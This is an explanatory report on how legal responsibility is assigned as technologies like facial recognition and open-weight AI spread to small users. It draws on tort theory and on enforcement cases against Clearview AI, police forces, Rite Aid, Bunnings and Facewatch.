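# Who is held accountable when a powerful technology spreads to small users: facial recognition, spyware, drones and open-weight AI

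## How responsibility is assigned when a technology spreads

According to a common view, once a technology becomes cheap and widespread, accountability for the harm it does shifts from the firms that develop it to the people who use it. Facial recognition, spyware and drones have all become cheap and widespread through commoditization, in which a capability once held by a few specialists becomes an interchangeable product that many can buy or copy. Commoditization ends in the turnkey product, which works on delivery and needs no expertise to run. Most of the new users are small, and they are very different defendants from a specialist firm.

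AI is now on the same path. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Small users can adapt such an open-weight model through fine-tuning, further training on a small amount of data, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, who favours open weights, concedes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that release is effectively irreversible and that the developer cannot then withdraw every copy, monitor what people do with the model or keep its safeguards in place. If accountability passes to users in practice and not only on paper, the law can still hold someone responsible after release. Otherwise, injured people may have nobody to collect compensation from.

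### The chain from maker to user

Cars illustrate the roles in the chain. The manufacturer is the developer, which builds the technology. The dealer is the supplier, which sells, hosts or distributes the finished product. A manufacturer with its own showrooms is both. The driver is the deployer, and so is a taxi firm that runs fifty cars. A garage that reprograms the engine to bypass the factory's speed limit is a modifier, whether it keeps the car or sells it on. A pedestrian hit by the car has no role in the chain, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a person in that position the "recipient".

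The vocabulary varies between fields, which causes confusion. Drone regulators use the term "operator", and data-protection law usually treats the deployer as a "controller". The developer is a "provider" under the EU's AI Act. Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model to a particular purpose, which is closer to a modifier. They call the party that uses the finished system the "user". So two people who agree that "deployers should answer for AI" may have different companies in mind.

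### Four places where a rule can act

The law of the road applies at four points in this chain, and *Responsibility follows control* uses several of them as a pattern for AI. Before a car goes on sale, the American government sets safety standards and the manufacturer certifies that the car meets them. Drivers must pass a test and stay under a blood-alcohol limit. After a crash, the injured person can sue. Finally, intermediaries have duties. A bar doesn't make or drive the car, but it can refuse to serve a drunk customer. It needs a licence, which it can lose, and in many states it can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

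Each way of assigning responsibility has a weakness. A duty on the maker covers every unit at once and takes effect before anyone gets hurt, but it stops protecting people if someone removes the safety feature. Duties on users can be tailored to how they use the technology, but inspectors have to be able to find them. A lawsuit requires a victim who knows who caused the harm and a defendant who can pay damages. Duties on intermediaries work only if many users cannot easily do without the marketplace, host or payment processor involved.

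### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The best-known test for choosing among these parties comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which gave tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, the phrase "cheapest cost avoider". Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005) restates the aim as minimising the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. By this standard, society should accept an accident that would cost more to prevent than to suffer.

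Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody is sure who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily strike a deal to get the cheapest avoider to act. A manufacturer can write conditions into its dealers' contracts, while a pedestrian cannot bargain with every driver in the city, so in case of doubt it is better to place the cost on the manufacturer first.

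Under the test, responsibility can fall on either the developer or the deployer, depending on who can take the relevant precaution at the lowest cost. For cars, that is the manufacturer when the brakes are bad and the driver when the driver is drunk. As a technology becomes a commodity, a safeguard that the developer builds once can cover thousands of deployers, so its cost per deployer falls, which strengthens the case for holding the developer responsible. But the developer also knows less about what each deployer is doing, which weakens that case.

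Coleman, a philosopher of law and a former student of Calabresi's, thinks the whole approach did more harm than good because it replaced the question of whether one person owes another compensation with the question of what society should do about accidents, and treated costs, rather than wrongs or violated rights, as what matters about them. The objection has some force here because much of the harm is deliberate. Somebody who uses spyware to stalk a former partner could avoid the harm at no cost by not doing it. Under Calabresi's test, the stalker is clearly the one to hold liable, but it is harder to know whether liability has any effect on that person.

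### When the user cannot pay

Suppose a precaution costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from $100,000 to $20,000. The precaution is worth buying because this $80,000 reduction is more than it costs.

Now suppose the decision belongs to a deployer with $200,000 in assets. It cannot lose more than it has, so the precaution lowers its expected loss from $2,000 to $400. The deployer skips the precaution because it would be spending $50,000 to save $1,600. Raising the damages to $20 million or $100 million would not change its decision.

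*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how liability gives injurers too little reason to take care when they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. An injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of a loss of size *ℓ*. The socially best level minimises *x + p(x)ℓ*. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than the loss minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, because they can lose no more than *y*. Injurers with fewer assets therefore take less care, and below some level of assets they take none.

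A second distortion affects the deployer's decision whether to engage in the activity at all. With the precaution, the activity costs society an expected $70,000, counting the precaution and the remaining risk. But a deployer who skips the precaution expects to pay only $2,000, and so will go ahead for any benefit above that amount.

The form of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays whenever it causes harm, the precaution in the example removes four-fifths of a deployer's expected liability and becomes worth buying once the deployer has about $6.25 million in assets. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution removes all of its expected liability and the threshold drops to $5 million. Shavell proves in general that the problem is milder under negligence, but a deployer with $200,000 is far below either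 threshold.

Being hard to find has much the same effect as being poor. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that scholars had used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and they propose separating insolvency from escaping detection. The two problems compound each other: if victims identify the deployer only one time in four, its $1,600 saving becomes $400. The problems also need different remedies. Compulsory insurance provides money to compensate victims when a defendant can't pay, while number plates help identify a driver who has fled.

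A commoditized market makes this worse because it has so many deployers. A thousand such deployers would cause an average of ten harms, worth $100 million in total, and courts could collect at most $2 million of that. Equipping each deployer separately with the safeguard would cost $50 million. If a developer could build the same safeguard into the product for less, the developer would be the cheaper avoider under Calabresi's test, as long as modifiers could not easily remove it.

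Shavell goes through the possible remedies, and each has a catch.

- Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. In the example the fair premium would drop from $100,000 to $20,000 for a deployer that took the precaution, which is reason enough to take it. If the insurer cannot see, a fully insured deployer has no reason to take care. Few would buy such cover voluntarily, since 98% of the premium would pay for losses the deployer would never have borne.
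- A minimum level of assets keeps out the judgment-proof. It also keeps out parties who could have paid for the expected harm though not for the worst case, a drawback that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, takes up again.
- Direct safety rules do not depend on anyone's wealth, but the regulator has to know what to require, and users who follow the rules still do not pay for the harm that remains.
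- Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose. Prisons are expensive, though, and the police must first find the offender.
- The law can extend liability to another party with a connection to the injurer. This reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

### Intermediaries as gatekeepers

An employer is the traditional example of such a party. It can train, watch and dismiss its staff, and it usually has more money than they do. The supplier of a mass-market product has no comparable control over its customers, but it can refuse to serve them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The standard cases are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and the law in effect makes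 them police those clients.

Whether gatekeeper liability works depends partly on the gatekeeper's assets and expertise. For deliberate wrongdoing, it also depends heavily on how easily wrongdoers can take their business elsewhere, according to Kraakman's (1998) survey of the field, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*. A drunk whom one bar turns away, for example, can walk to the next. Commoditization tends to give wrongdoers more suppliers to choose from. But thousands of small deployers may still depend on the same few hosts or payment firms, in which case regulating those firms can be effective even where regulating each deployer is not.

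Both patterns seem to be present in AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It describes resources concentrated at the top of the chain, and use and risk expanding rapidly at the bottom. The search started from 36 large model providers, so it covers the organisations around them best and is most likely to miss small actors who modify models on their own.

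Gatekeeping has drawbacks too. Kraakman reports an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a firm strictly liable for its employees' misconduct may choose not to look for wrongdoing, because what it finds can be used to establish its own liability. A marketplace or a model host could avoid investigating its customers for the same reason. One answer is to make the firm liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which deals with corporate wrongdoing, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it to direct liability deters more cost-effectively than the alternatives, which is hard to establish. *The New Gatekeepers* describes large firms that must inspect and discipline the companies they contract with. This helps regulators who are short of resources but can give the enforcing firm unaccountable authority.

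### The problem of many hands

These theories all assume that someone can work out who was able to prevent the harm. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described how hard this is in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that no single official seems responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s.

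Knowledge of the risks is especially divided in an AI supply chain. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model to the setting where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand that setting best but may know nothing of the weaknesses earlier in the chain. Some risks belong to no single party because they arise only when different firms' components are combined. Fine-tuning widens the gap in knowledge. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that a modifier need not know how the original model was built, and that its builders need not know that it will be modified or for what purpose.

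Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated user remaining primarily responsible. *Responsibility follows control* reaches a similar position. This is a sensible account of who deserves blame, but it runs into Shavell's problem. If a court assigns 70% of the responsibility to a deployer with no money, the victim bears that 70% of the loss, unless the law lets the victim collect the whole sum from another responsible party. Employers can be made to pay in this way when their employees cause harm at work. It is much harder to decide whether developers should have to pay for harm caused by strangers.

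### Legal responsibility and enforcement

Legal responsibility is the duty or liability that a rule places on a named party. Enforcement is what regulators, prosecutors and courts actually make a party pay, stop or change. Calabresi and Melamed treat these as separate steps. In their account, a state first decides whose interest should prevail, then must enforce that decision or the stronger party wins anyway. The deployer in the example can be legally responsible for the full $10 million but pay at most $200,000.

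So the claim that accountability shifts to deployers is really two claims. One is about whom the rules name and the other is about who bears the consequences, and evidence for the first is no evidence for the second. The same questions apply to facial recognition, spyware, drones and open-weight AI:

- Whom did the law name? The answer is in statutes and judgments, and it may be several parties at once.
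- Whom did regulators, prosecutors or courts reach? A fine that nobody collects does not count, and neither does an order that a company abroad ignores.
- What did the injured person get? A regulator can win a large penalty that goes entirely to the treasury.
- Which measure changed behaviour? A product may leave the market because of a fine, a lawsuit or a payment firm that stopped handling the sales, and it takes the dates and documents of the particular case to tell these apart.

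## Clearview AI and its police customers

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, sells police forces a search engine for faces. It is both the developer and the supplier, and the police are the deployers. Regulators and courts in Europe, Australia and the United States have acted against the company since 2020. EU regulators alone have fined it more than €90 million, and there is no sign that it has paid any of this. Police forces have faced much smaller penalties over facial recognition, but some have paid and changed their rules.

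### How the search works

The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a British ruling, describes the product in detail. Programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the pictures on them, along with the web address, any caption and any name on the social media profile. Clearview discards pictures without faces. For each remaining face, its software computes a template, a long list of numbers representing what distinguishes that face from others. The database stores similar templates close together, which makes searching efficient. In October 2022 it held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

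An officer who wants to identify a stranger uploads a photograph. The software turns it into a template, compares it with stored templates and returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity, each with a link to the page it came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. The officer gets no percentage and no verdict on whether two pictures show the same person. The officer can often learn the person's name, job, friends and whereabouts by following the links.

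Clearview sells a ready-made service. Without it, a detective can check a photograph against pictures the government already holds, but these leave out most people who have never come to the attention of the police. Collecting billions of other faces takes engineers, servers and years of scraping, which a small force could never afford. Clearview does this work once and spreads the cost over all its customers, who can buy access in small amounts. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted just six accounts, for missing-person investigations, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026).

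Clearview's software scored above 99% in accuracy tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Even so, a database this large contains many lookalikes. If the software wrongly matched only one image in 100 million, a search of 20 billion images would return 200 wrong ones. Clearview's terms require police to confirm any match by other means before they act on it, which formally makes the deployer responsible for catching errors.

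### The European fines

Regulators treated Clearview as a data controller in its own right, even though police forces run the searches, because it collects and processes images of people's faces. The regulators could therefore act against the company without showing that any police force had misused a search.

The British campaign group Privacy International and others complained about Clearview in five countries in 2021. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on people in their countries. The French regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch regulator followed in May 2024 with the largest fine, €30.5 million. According to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators, Clearview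 had no legal basis for processing Dutch people's faces, had not properly informed them and had not answered two people's requests for their own data. The Dutch regulator also issued four orders to end the violations, with further penalties if Clearview disobeyed.

These sums total nearly €96 million. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, written after a British ruling of October 2025, states that Clearview has "rejected, ignored or evaded" its fines. Privacy International is a party to the dispute, but its account fits the company's own position. Clearview's chief lawyer called the Dutch decision unenforceable, with some justification. The company has no office in the EU and hosts its servers in Virginia, so a European regulator has little to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines.

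In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Authorities can collect a fine only from assets within their reach, but a criminal conviction would put the managers personally at risk, at least if they travelled to Europe.

### The British case

Clearview contested the case against it in Britain, which shows how long a supplier can dispute jurisdiction before anyone decides whether it broke the law. In November 2021 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data-protection law, warned Clearview that it could face a fine of more than £17 million. In May 2022 the Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million and issued a notice ordering it to change its conduct. Clearview's lawyer told Computer Weekly that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company and that it did no business in the UK.

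At least five British law-enforcement bodies had tried Clearview's tool and run 721 searches, according to Linklaters' *UK – Empty threats?*, a law firm's commentary on the fine. That trial ended in March 2020, and the Commissioner did not rely on it to establish jurisdiction.

The dispute was about two provisions of the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One extends the law to foreign companies whose data processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The other excludes certain activities from the law. The Commissioner accepted that the law does not cover data processing by foreign governments, because one state cannot bind another.

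In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring, but it overturned the fine because the customers were foreign police and security agencies, which placed the processing outside the law. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reversed that decision. The judges read the exclusion for foreign agencies narrowly and the word "monitoring" broadly. In their view, a company can monitor people by automatically collecting and sorting data with the aim of profiling them later, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by somebody else.

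The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Before that could happen, Clearview won permission in December 2025 to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December.

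Clearview's arguments are better than its reputation might suggest. Its customers include police in Brazil, Mexico and Panama. If the Brazilian police built a face database themselves, British law would not apply to them, however many British faces it contained. Clearview argues that British law should not apply just because they hired a contractor instead. A British order to delete faces would take away a tool that foreign police use to investigate crimes in their own countries.

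Clearview also denies that it monitors anyone. It says it runs a search engine, and that only the client who looks at the results draws conclusions about a person's behaviour. The recitals to the GDPR give this reading some support, because they describe monitoring in terms of tracking people on the internet. Clearview cannot tell where most of the people in its pictures live, and it estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data. The company argues that a deletion order could therefore end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

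The argument about contractors seems the weaker of the two. State immunity stops British courts from judging Brazil, but fining an American company for copying photographs does not require them to do so. The Upper Tribunal thought Clearview was no more "merged" with its customers than any firm that sends electronic data to a client. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that, according to Privacy International, Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities. Whether the company monitors anyone is a harder question, since many archives and search engines also copy photographs of people. Unlike them, Clearview built its database to identify people by their faces.

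Accepting both arguments would have the odd result that nobody in Britain could hold either Clearview or its customers responsible. Responsibility would shift from Clearview to its customers because they do any monitoring, but the customers would escape it because they are foreign states.

If Clearview loses in the Court of Appeal, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the company broke the law. If the tribunal upholds the fine, the Commissioner will have the same trouble collecting it as his European counterparts have.

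### The Illinois settlement

Clearview could not rely on distance to avoid enforcement in the United States, where it is based. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, forbids private companies from collecting people's biometric data, such as face templates, without written consent, or from profiting from the data they hold. It also lets individuals sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

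Clearview faced its first class action in January 2020, days after a *New York Times* exposé. If a million Illinois residents were in the database and each won the lowest award, $1,000, Clearview would owe $1 billion. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling that limited damages to one recovery per person, including in pending cases. The $1 billion estimate already counts only one recovery per person, so the ruling would not reduce it.

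The trial judge in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, accepted an estimate that Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024. Little of that was cash. The company was easy to find but largely judgment-proof. The mediator, a retired judge who had seen its accounts, reported that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. If it had gone bankrupt, secured creditors would have been paid before the victims.

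The two sides therefore agreed on a payment tied to the company's value. The class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake, worth an estimated $51.75 million, if Clearview went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval, if he did so by the end of September 2027. Lawyers would take 39.1% of the proceeds. At the estimated value, that would leave about $31.5 million, or an average of about $31 each if a million people claimed.

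All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. According to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*, 23 state attorneys general opposed the deal. One complaint was that it would make the victims something like shareholders, who would gain as Clearview's business grew.

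In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement because of how the lawyers had divided the money. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but no one in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, wrote that paying victims in equity was acceptable, given that the likely alternative was bankruptcy. The court also accepted that the deal put no new limits on Clearview's business. The case went back to the trial court. Clearview's lawyer said the company had begun setting aside revenue for the fund in March 2025, but six and a half years after the first lawsuit the class had received nothing.

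Clearview stopped selling to private businesses during the litigation. Macy's, the department store, was a defendant in the same case because it had been a customer. In May 2022 Clearview settled a separate suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and a court permanently barred it from giving private parties access to the database except in compliance with the Illinois law. The First-tier Tribunal credits that settlement with ending the private sales, but it also accepted evidence that Clearview decided to cut off its remaining non-government users in May 2020, after the class actions had begun. The threat of damages or the bad publicity probably ended those sales, and the injunction made it hard to resume them.

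Clearview also tried to keep Illinois out of its database by blocking searches of photographs taken there and no longer making templates from images whose metadata or web address pointed to the state. Few images carry location data, so these filters probably miss most pictures of Illinois residents. Residents can also opt out. When new privacy laws in other states required it, Clearview extended that option to them or stopped doing business there. Illinois got Clearview to change its practices, which far larger fines in Europe did not do.

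### Police forces as defendants

European regulators had much less trouble enforcing the law against the police than against Clearview. In February 2021 the Swedish data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. It also ordered the force to train its staff and, as far as possible, to get Clearview to erase the data officers had sent it. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine on Clearview in 2024, it warned that using the service was also illegal and that Dutch organisations using it could expect heavy fines.

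In the United States, the best-known cases against police over facial recognition concern false matches. Robert Williams's case in Detroit, which involved a supplier other than Clearview, began with the theft of watches from a shop in October 2018. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), the security footage was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. Facial recognition software still returned Williams as a possible match. Police arrested him more than a year after the theft and held him for 30 hours.

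Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or put the person's photograph in a line-up without independent evidence. They must also train officers and review every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The line-up rule addresses the risk that a witness will repeat the software's mistake. The software is designed to find people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees a wrong match in a line-up may well pick that person too, and police then treat the identification as separate evidence.

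Other people have found it harder to win damages. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, and she spent 10 hours in jail. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), a judge called this troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer, though her arrest helped change the city's practice.

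New cases kept coming in 2026. A man named Dillon sued the small Florida city of Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home, over his arrest in a child-luring case. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the police relied on a false match and then on a photo line-up tainted by that match, a practice that Detroit had given up. Jason Killinger, a truck driver, is suing Reno over his 2023 arrest at a casino after a "100% match", according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

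A ruling in Kentucky may make such suits easier to win. American officials usually have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In November 2026 a federal judge denied it to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely on a facial recognition match, according to a news summary in Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026).

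### Why the police were easier to reach

A person who is wrongly arrested knows whom to sue, because a police force has an address, a public budget and officers who sign the warrant applications. The force cannot move its servers to another country, and the city can usually pay damages. Clearview had no such ties to Europe, and in Illinois, where courts could reach it, it had too little money to compensate everyone it had affected. It could also add a billion faces to its database without a comparable increase in the money it had to pay claims.

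Police forces are therefore easier to hold accountable in court than most users of a cheap technology. Enforcement is still slow because it works on one force at a time. The Detroit settlement binds only Detroit, and the United States has about 18,000 law-enforcement agencies. An order against Clearview would cover all of its customers at once, if the company obeyed it.

Governments can also put pressure on the company as buyers. In December 2026, House Democrats were questioning Clearview and 11 other suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security about their contracts and safeguards (IBTimes UK, *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions*, 2026). Europe has already tested part of this approach. Clearview had no customers in the EU or the UK by the time of the British hearing in 2022, and the Swedish fine may have helped deter police forces. But even without European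 customers, Clearview can still collect Europeans' faces, and police elsewhere can search for them.

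## Facial recognition in shops

Shops use facial recognition to check whether a person walking in is on a list of suspected thieves, which is a narrower purpose than that of a detective who uses Clearview to find a stranger's name. The cameras, software and list come as a ready-to-use package, so both convenience stores and national supermarket chains can use them. Regulators in the United States, Australia and Spain have acted against retailers that use the technology. Britain's regulator told the country's main supplier in 2022 that it had broken the law, but imposed no penalty.

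### One alert, step by step

Facewatch runs the largest network of this kind in the UK, and its customers share a watchlist. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how the list works, partly from a complaint that lawyers for the campaign group Big Brother Watch sent to the regulator in 2022. An alert involves five steps:

1. A shop worker who suspects someone of theft uploads a report with a photograph, the date and a short summary. The retailer controls this step. Its staff need no police report, let alone a conviction, and under the user guide cited in the complaint the incident could be up to two years old.
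2. Facewatch converts the photograph into a template and decides which other shops should receive it. The complaint gave a radius of eight miles in London and 46 in very rural areas.
3. A camera in another shop captures the face of everyone who comes in, and software compares each face with the local list. A human reviewer then checks any match. Facewatch controls this step, although it did not develop all of the software. It has licensed facial recognition from Amazon and RealNetworks, according to Biometric Update.
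4. Facewatch sends an alert to the shop, where staff can see it on a phone.
5. Staff look for the person and decide what to do, which may mean ordering them to leave. The second retailer controls this step.

A shop can therefore eject someone its staff have never seen because a worker at a different company reported them. People on the list often find out only when a guard walks up to them. An eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of the area of Greater London, so one careless report can affect where a person shops across much of a city. For example, shops in Danielle Horan's area received her biometric data along with a false accusation of theft, and staff twice removed her from stores, according to a briefing by Big Brother Watch (2026).

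### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid kept its own watchlist and used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, with technology from two suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but the complaint by the FTC (2023) describes the alleged failures in unusual detail.

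Rite Aid controlled most of the steps. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they enrolled at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the photographs were blurry or badly lit. Rite Aid also chose, in consultation with its suppliers, how similar two faces had to be before the system sent an alert. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so staff couldn't tell a doubtful match from a strong one.

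Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. More than 5,000 alerts in that period came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had listed the person. One photograph that staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020 had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. The system also matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and they called the police before noticing the mistake. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of another false match.

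The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested either system for accuracy, before or after introducing it, and had not asked either supplier for test results. The company could have found many of the errors without a formal test by checking where the alerts came from, since the same shoplifter is unlikely to visit New York and California within a day.

The suppliers had protected themselves. One disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract, and stated in some of its alerts that the customer would bear the cost of correcting wrong information. The other warned in its alerts that a match was only "probable". The complaint names neither company, as the law firm Manatt notes in *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*.

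Calabresi's test only partly justifies leaving out the suppliers. Rite Aid could have prevented errors caused by bad photographs and untrained staff at the lowest cost, but the suppliers could have tested their software more cheaply than each of their customers could. The contract settled which of the two firms would pay for mistakes, and the shoppers harmed by them had no say in it.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. The order could therefore affect the suppliers only through Rite Aid. If Rite Aid used such a system after the ban, it would have to tell people when it added them to its database.

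Rite Aid paid no fine, and the announced terms included no compensation for shoppers. The company had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, so much of a large fine might have gone unpaid. It had also stopped using facial recognition three years before the ban. The order probably did more to warn other American retailers than to restrain Rite Aid.

### Bunnings

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition in more than 60 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. The system compared every customer's face with a database of people the company considered high-risk. In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken privacy law by collecting images of people's faces. Her office, the OAIC, put the number of people at "likely hundreds of thousands".

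Bunnings challenged the finding and won on the most important point in February 2026, when the Administrative Review Tribunal decided that it could scan customers without consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people in its stores. Australian law generally requires consent before a company collects biometric data, with exceptions that include dealing with serious threats and unlawful activity. Kind had asked whether facial recognition was an effective response to repeat offenders, whether less intrusive alternatives existed and whether the intrusion was proportionate. The tribunal accepted those criteria but reached the opposite conclusion.

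The OAIC explains that the tribunal relied heavily on Bunnings' circumstances. The company had a serious problem with violence and theft by repeat offenders, its stores are very large, and it sells axes and drills that an attacker can pick up off the shelf. It also had protections for the data. A bookshop would find it much harder to make the same argument.

The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly notified customers and lacked adequate policies for the system. It said Bunnings should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, the OAIC reported. It also agreed that a company collects personal information even if it holds an image of a face for only a moment. A shop therefore can't avoid the law by instantly deleting the images of people who aren't on its list.

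Kind did not appeal. Her office has since updated its guidance to reflect the ruling, and it still expects retailers to assess each proposed use separately. She described the decision as a useful case study "rather than a green light". Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* is more critical, particularly about the loss of consent. The OAIC says a similar case against the discount chain Kmart goes to the tribunal in early 2027.

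Bunnings can use facial recognition again if it corrects its notices and privacy policy. It had suspended the system during the commissioner's investigation, so the investigation interrupted the scanning more than the final ruling did. The remaining duties are mostly to explain and document the system's use. A chain with a legal department can manage these, but a small shop may find them much harder, and a regulator would have to check such shops one at a time.

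### The British regulator and Facewatch

A single supplier at the centre of a network should make enforcement easier. Facewatch calls itself the data controller for the whole network and argues that this relieves retailers of the regulatory burden. If so, one order against Facewatch could change how every shop on the network uses the list.

In February 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told Facewatch that its processing did not properly balance its own and its customers' interests against people's rights. It listed breaches on eight points of data-protection law, covering fairness and transparency, how long the company kept data, its handling of biometric and criminal-offence data, and children's rights. But in March 2023 the ICO (2023) closed the case without a penalty, citing steps that Facewatch had taken or promised. The details are blacked out in the published letter,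 but an ICO official told the *New York Times* that the steps included putting up more signs in shops, sharing information about fewer offenders and sending fewer alerts.

Facewatch used the outcome in its advertising. It claimed that the regulator had found it "fully compliant" and put the ICO's logo on a banner at a trade event, according to Big Brother Watch (2023). The ICO replied publicly that it had given no blanket approval and asked the company to remove the logo. Spain's regulator had been stricter under the European version of the same law, fining a supermarket chain €2.5 million for using live facial recognition in its stores.

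Unlike Clearview, Facewatch is a British company, and it let inspectors visit and answered their questions. The ICO agreed with Facewatch that preventing crime was a legitimate interest, and chose to advise the company rather than take enforcement action. That can be sensible when a company is willing to fix its practices, but it makes the regulator's response to later complaints more important. In its letter, the ICO warned that it would revisit the matter if it learned of further incidents, and might then take enforcement action.

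### "Human error"

On 29 April 2025, a member of staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. The store had accused him of stealing £75 of goods on 9 April. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case* (Shipton, 2026) reports that he had in fact bought £7 of cat treats that day, and that security footage showed him paying for them.

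The software had identified Long correctly, but the report about him was false. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch replied that its users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit, and that it had suspended the user responsible. Watching the footage before filing the report would have prevented this. B&M could have required its staff to watch it, and Facewatch could have demanded proof before accepting the entry.

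Early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London mistakenly ejected Warren Rajah after Facewatch sent an alert about someone else. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* quotes Facewatch as saying that it "did not play any part" in staff approaching him. Sainsbury's also said the technology was not at fault. It apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

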